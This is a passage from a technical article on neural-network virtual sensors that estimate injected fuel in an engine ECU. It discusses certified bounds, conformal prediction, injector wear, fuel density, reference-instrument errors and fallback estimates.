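The strictest version accepts a reading only if it lies inside a perturbation set that the verifier has checked. The ECU then tests an assumption of the proof at every injection. With 1,000 test points and 40 inputs, the ECU would store 40,000 numbers, or 80 kB at two bytes each. However, many normal injections may fall outside small perturbation sets around 1,000 points, and the car would then use its fallback most of the time. Developers would need more test points or fewer inputs.

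All these methods use only the inputs. If a new fuel or a worn nozzle changes the injected quantity without changing the readings, the estimate is wrong even though the inputs resemble the training data.

### Uncertainty intervals and conformal prediction

A virtual sensor can output a range as well as a single value, so the controller can act cautiously when the range is wide. Zinage and colleagues' Gaussian process for NOx does this, but its range is reliable only if the statistical model fits the engine.

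Conformal prediction can add a range to any trained network without such a model:

1. Set aside n measured injections that the network has not seen.
2. For each one, calculate how far the estimate is below the true value, as a percentage.
3. Sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted failure rate α, take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 injections and α = 1%, the chosen value is the 990th smallest shortfall. If it is 5%, the sensor reads no more than 5% low in at least 99% of new injections, on average over repeated calibrations. This holds if a new injection comes from the same source as the other 999, because its shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, and 990 of those places are at or below the chosen value.

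That condition is called exchangeability, and it requires that the order of the old and new injections carry no information. Engine data violate it because the bench covers operating points in different proportions from real traffic, the injector in the car is older, and the next fuel may be different. Recalculating the limit with recent data would help, but customers' cars have no instrument that measures the true value.

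The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so it can hold even when failures are concentrated in rare conditions such as cold starts. Testing on a random sample has the same limitation. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 calibration injections.

Conformal prediction uses calibration data that already contain the real noise, so developers do not have to assume a noise limit, as they do for a certified bound. Its range is also usually narrower, because random errors partly cancel. However, the calibration data may not include a lasting electrical fault, which distorts every reading in the same direction. The imagined safety case could use conformal prediction to estimate typical performance and the certified bound to limit the harm from such faults.

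### Ageing and recalibration

Deposits can narrow an injector's holes, and wear can widen them. If the holes of the imagined injector grow by 3%, it delivers about 3% more fuel at the same pressure and opening time. The sensor then reads about 3% low, which is twice its allowance for wear.

Developers can include data from worn injectors in the training set, but the network can account for wear only if wear also changes the pressure signal. Otherwise it learns an average of new and worn injectors and is slightly wrong for both.

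Recalibration needs a second way to determine how much fuel was injected. Some diesel ECUs inject tiny amounts of fuel while the car is coasting and infer the quantity from the small rise in engine speed. This works only for small injections, so it cannot confirm the estimate at full load. An industrial operator can connect a fuel meter during a service and compare its total with the estimated total. Between services, the wear allowance has to cover any change.

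The simplest recalibration multiplies every estimate by a correction factor c. The certified limits ℓ and u then become c·ℓ and c·u, so engineers do not have to rerun the verifier, as they would after retraining.

If the comparison value is too low, the correction will make the ECU's readings too low. With a correction of up to 3% in either direction, a certified shortfall of 6% could become 8.8%, since 0.94 × 0.97 is 0.912. The ECU should therefore limit the correction and request a service when the correction reaches that limit.

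### New fuels

At a given pressure and opening time, the mass of fuel flowing through an injector rises roughly with the square root of the fuel's density. If the approved diesel fuels range from 820 to 845 kg per cubic metre, a network trained on the lightest would read 1.5% low with the densest. The allowance in the table comes from this error.

Renewable diesel from hydrotreated vegetable oil has a density of about 780 kg/m³. The same network would read about 2.5% high on this fuel, so the engine would receive too little fuel and lose some power, without violating the safety goal. The opposite change is worse, because a network trained only on renewable diesel would read 3.9% low on the densest ordinary diesel.

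The manufacturer can limit its approval to fuels that the bench tests covered, but cannot control what owners put in the tank. A density sensor would detect a change of fuel at extra cost. The ECU could also recalibrate after refuelling, although it would have difficulty distinguishing a denser fuel from a worn injector. The cause hardly affects the correction needed at the time, but a correction for fuel becomes wrong at the next fill-up, while a correction for wear is still needed.

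### Errors in the reference measurements

Verification and conformal prediction, like training and testing, rely on the laboratory's values, so none of them reveals an offset in the laboratory's instrument. If the instrument reads 3% low instead of the assumed 1%, the total in the hypothetical budget rises from 12.2% to 14.2%, and the engine can receive almost 17% too much fuel.

Only a measurement that works on a different principle, such as weighing the fuel tank, can reveal this. At 6,000 injections a minute of 20 mg each, the engine uses 1.2 kg in ten minutes, which a scale accurate to 1 gram can measure to within 0.1%. Weighing checks only the average injection, so an instrument that reads high for small injections and low for large ones could still pass. The laboratory should therefore repeat the test at several fuel quantities.

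### Fallback estimates

When a check fails, the ECU immediately needs another value for the fuel quantity. In the imagined car, it takes this value from a map of fuel quantity against pressure and opening time. If the map can be 20% low, the engine could receive 25% too much fuel. The ECU therefore also reduces the fuel target by 8%, which limits the fuel to 0.92/0.8 = 1.15 times the driver's request. This meets the safety goal, but the driver loses some power.

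The fallback must not depend on the component that failed. A map that uses fuel pressure cannot be used after the pressure sensor fails, so the ECU would need a value based on the commanded pressure instead. *Simulation of Virtual Redundant Sensor Models for Safety-Related Applications* describes the general approach as fault-tolerant control, in which a system keeps working despite failed sensors or wrong measurements. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Virtual Sensors Based on Artificial Intelligence*, Sieberg and Schramm (2022) developed a hybrid method that guards against unreliable network estimates of how far a car leans in a bend, and tested it in simulation together with the car's motion control system.

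Another option is to replace the failed input with its average, as Brandt and colleagues did. The developers can verify this mode in advance by fixing that input at its average and computing a new certified bound at each test point. One extra run per physical sensor covers all single-sensor failures, although the bound may be much looser.

Holding the last good estimate is acceptable only for quantities that change slowly. The amount of injected fuel can change from one combustion to the next, so an old estimate of it soon becomes useless. *Energy-Efficient Operation of Neural Operators for Virtual Sensing* (Yoo, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that estimate temperatures inside a fuel cell. When the models made a new estimate for each of 2,642 observations, the typical error was 0.011 °C for a simple linear model and 0.038 °C for a neural network. When each estimate stayed in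 use for 60 observations, both errors rose to about 0.11 °C. Accuracy at release is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a system that often works with old values.

### How central should the proof be?

Wong and colleagues hope that provable guarantees will restore confidence in neural networks for high-stakes uses. For a small network, their case is strong. The exact calculation takes only minutes, so developers can repeat it after every retraining, and it finds errors that ordinary tests would almost certainly miss. The verifier also requires a numerical noise limit, so developers have to write down an assumption they might otherwise leave vague.

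The opposing view is that data quality and monitoring deserve most of the effort, because real failures usually start with something the proof does not cover. The gas-turbine results support this view, since a bound for 1% noise does not apply when one input has an undetected error of 29%. So do the Bologna results, where the NOx error was either 7% or more than 30%, depending on the choice of training faults. A precise bound may also give managers and assessors more confidence than its assumptions justify.

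The two views disagree mainly about where to spend money and attention, because each kind of evidence depends on the other. A proof can show how the network responds to the small errors that monitoring lets through, but it cannot show that larger errors will trigger an alarm. For a network of 32 units, the proof takes so few resources that a developer would need a good reason to omit it. The proof matters less if the engine has an independent measurement of the same quantity, or if the developers can show that sensor errors rarely reinforce one another. For large or recurrent networks, where proofs are harder to obtain, most of the evidence has to come from data and monitoring.

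In the imagined car, most of the remaining budget should go to the pressure sensor. Better training might cut the certified shortfall from 6% to 5%, but an undetected pressure error of 5% adds 4.5 points to the shortfall. A second pressure sensor would therefore probably improve safety more than a better network.
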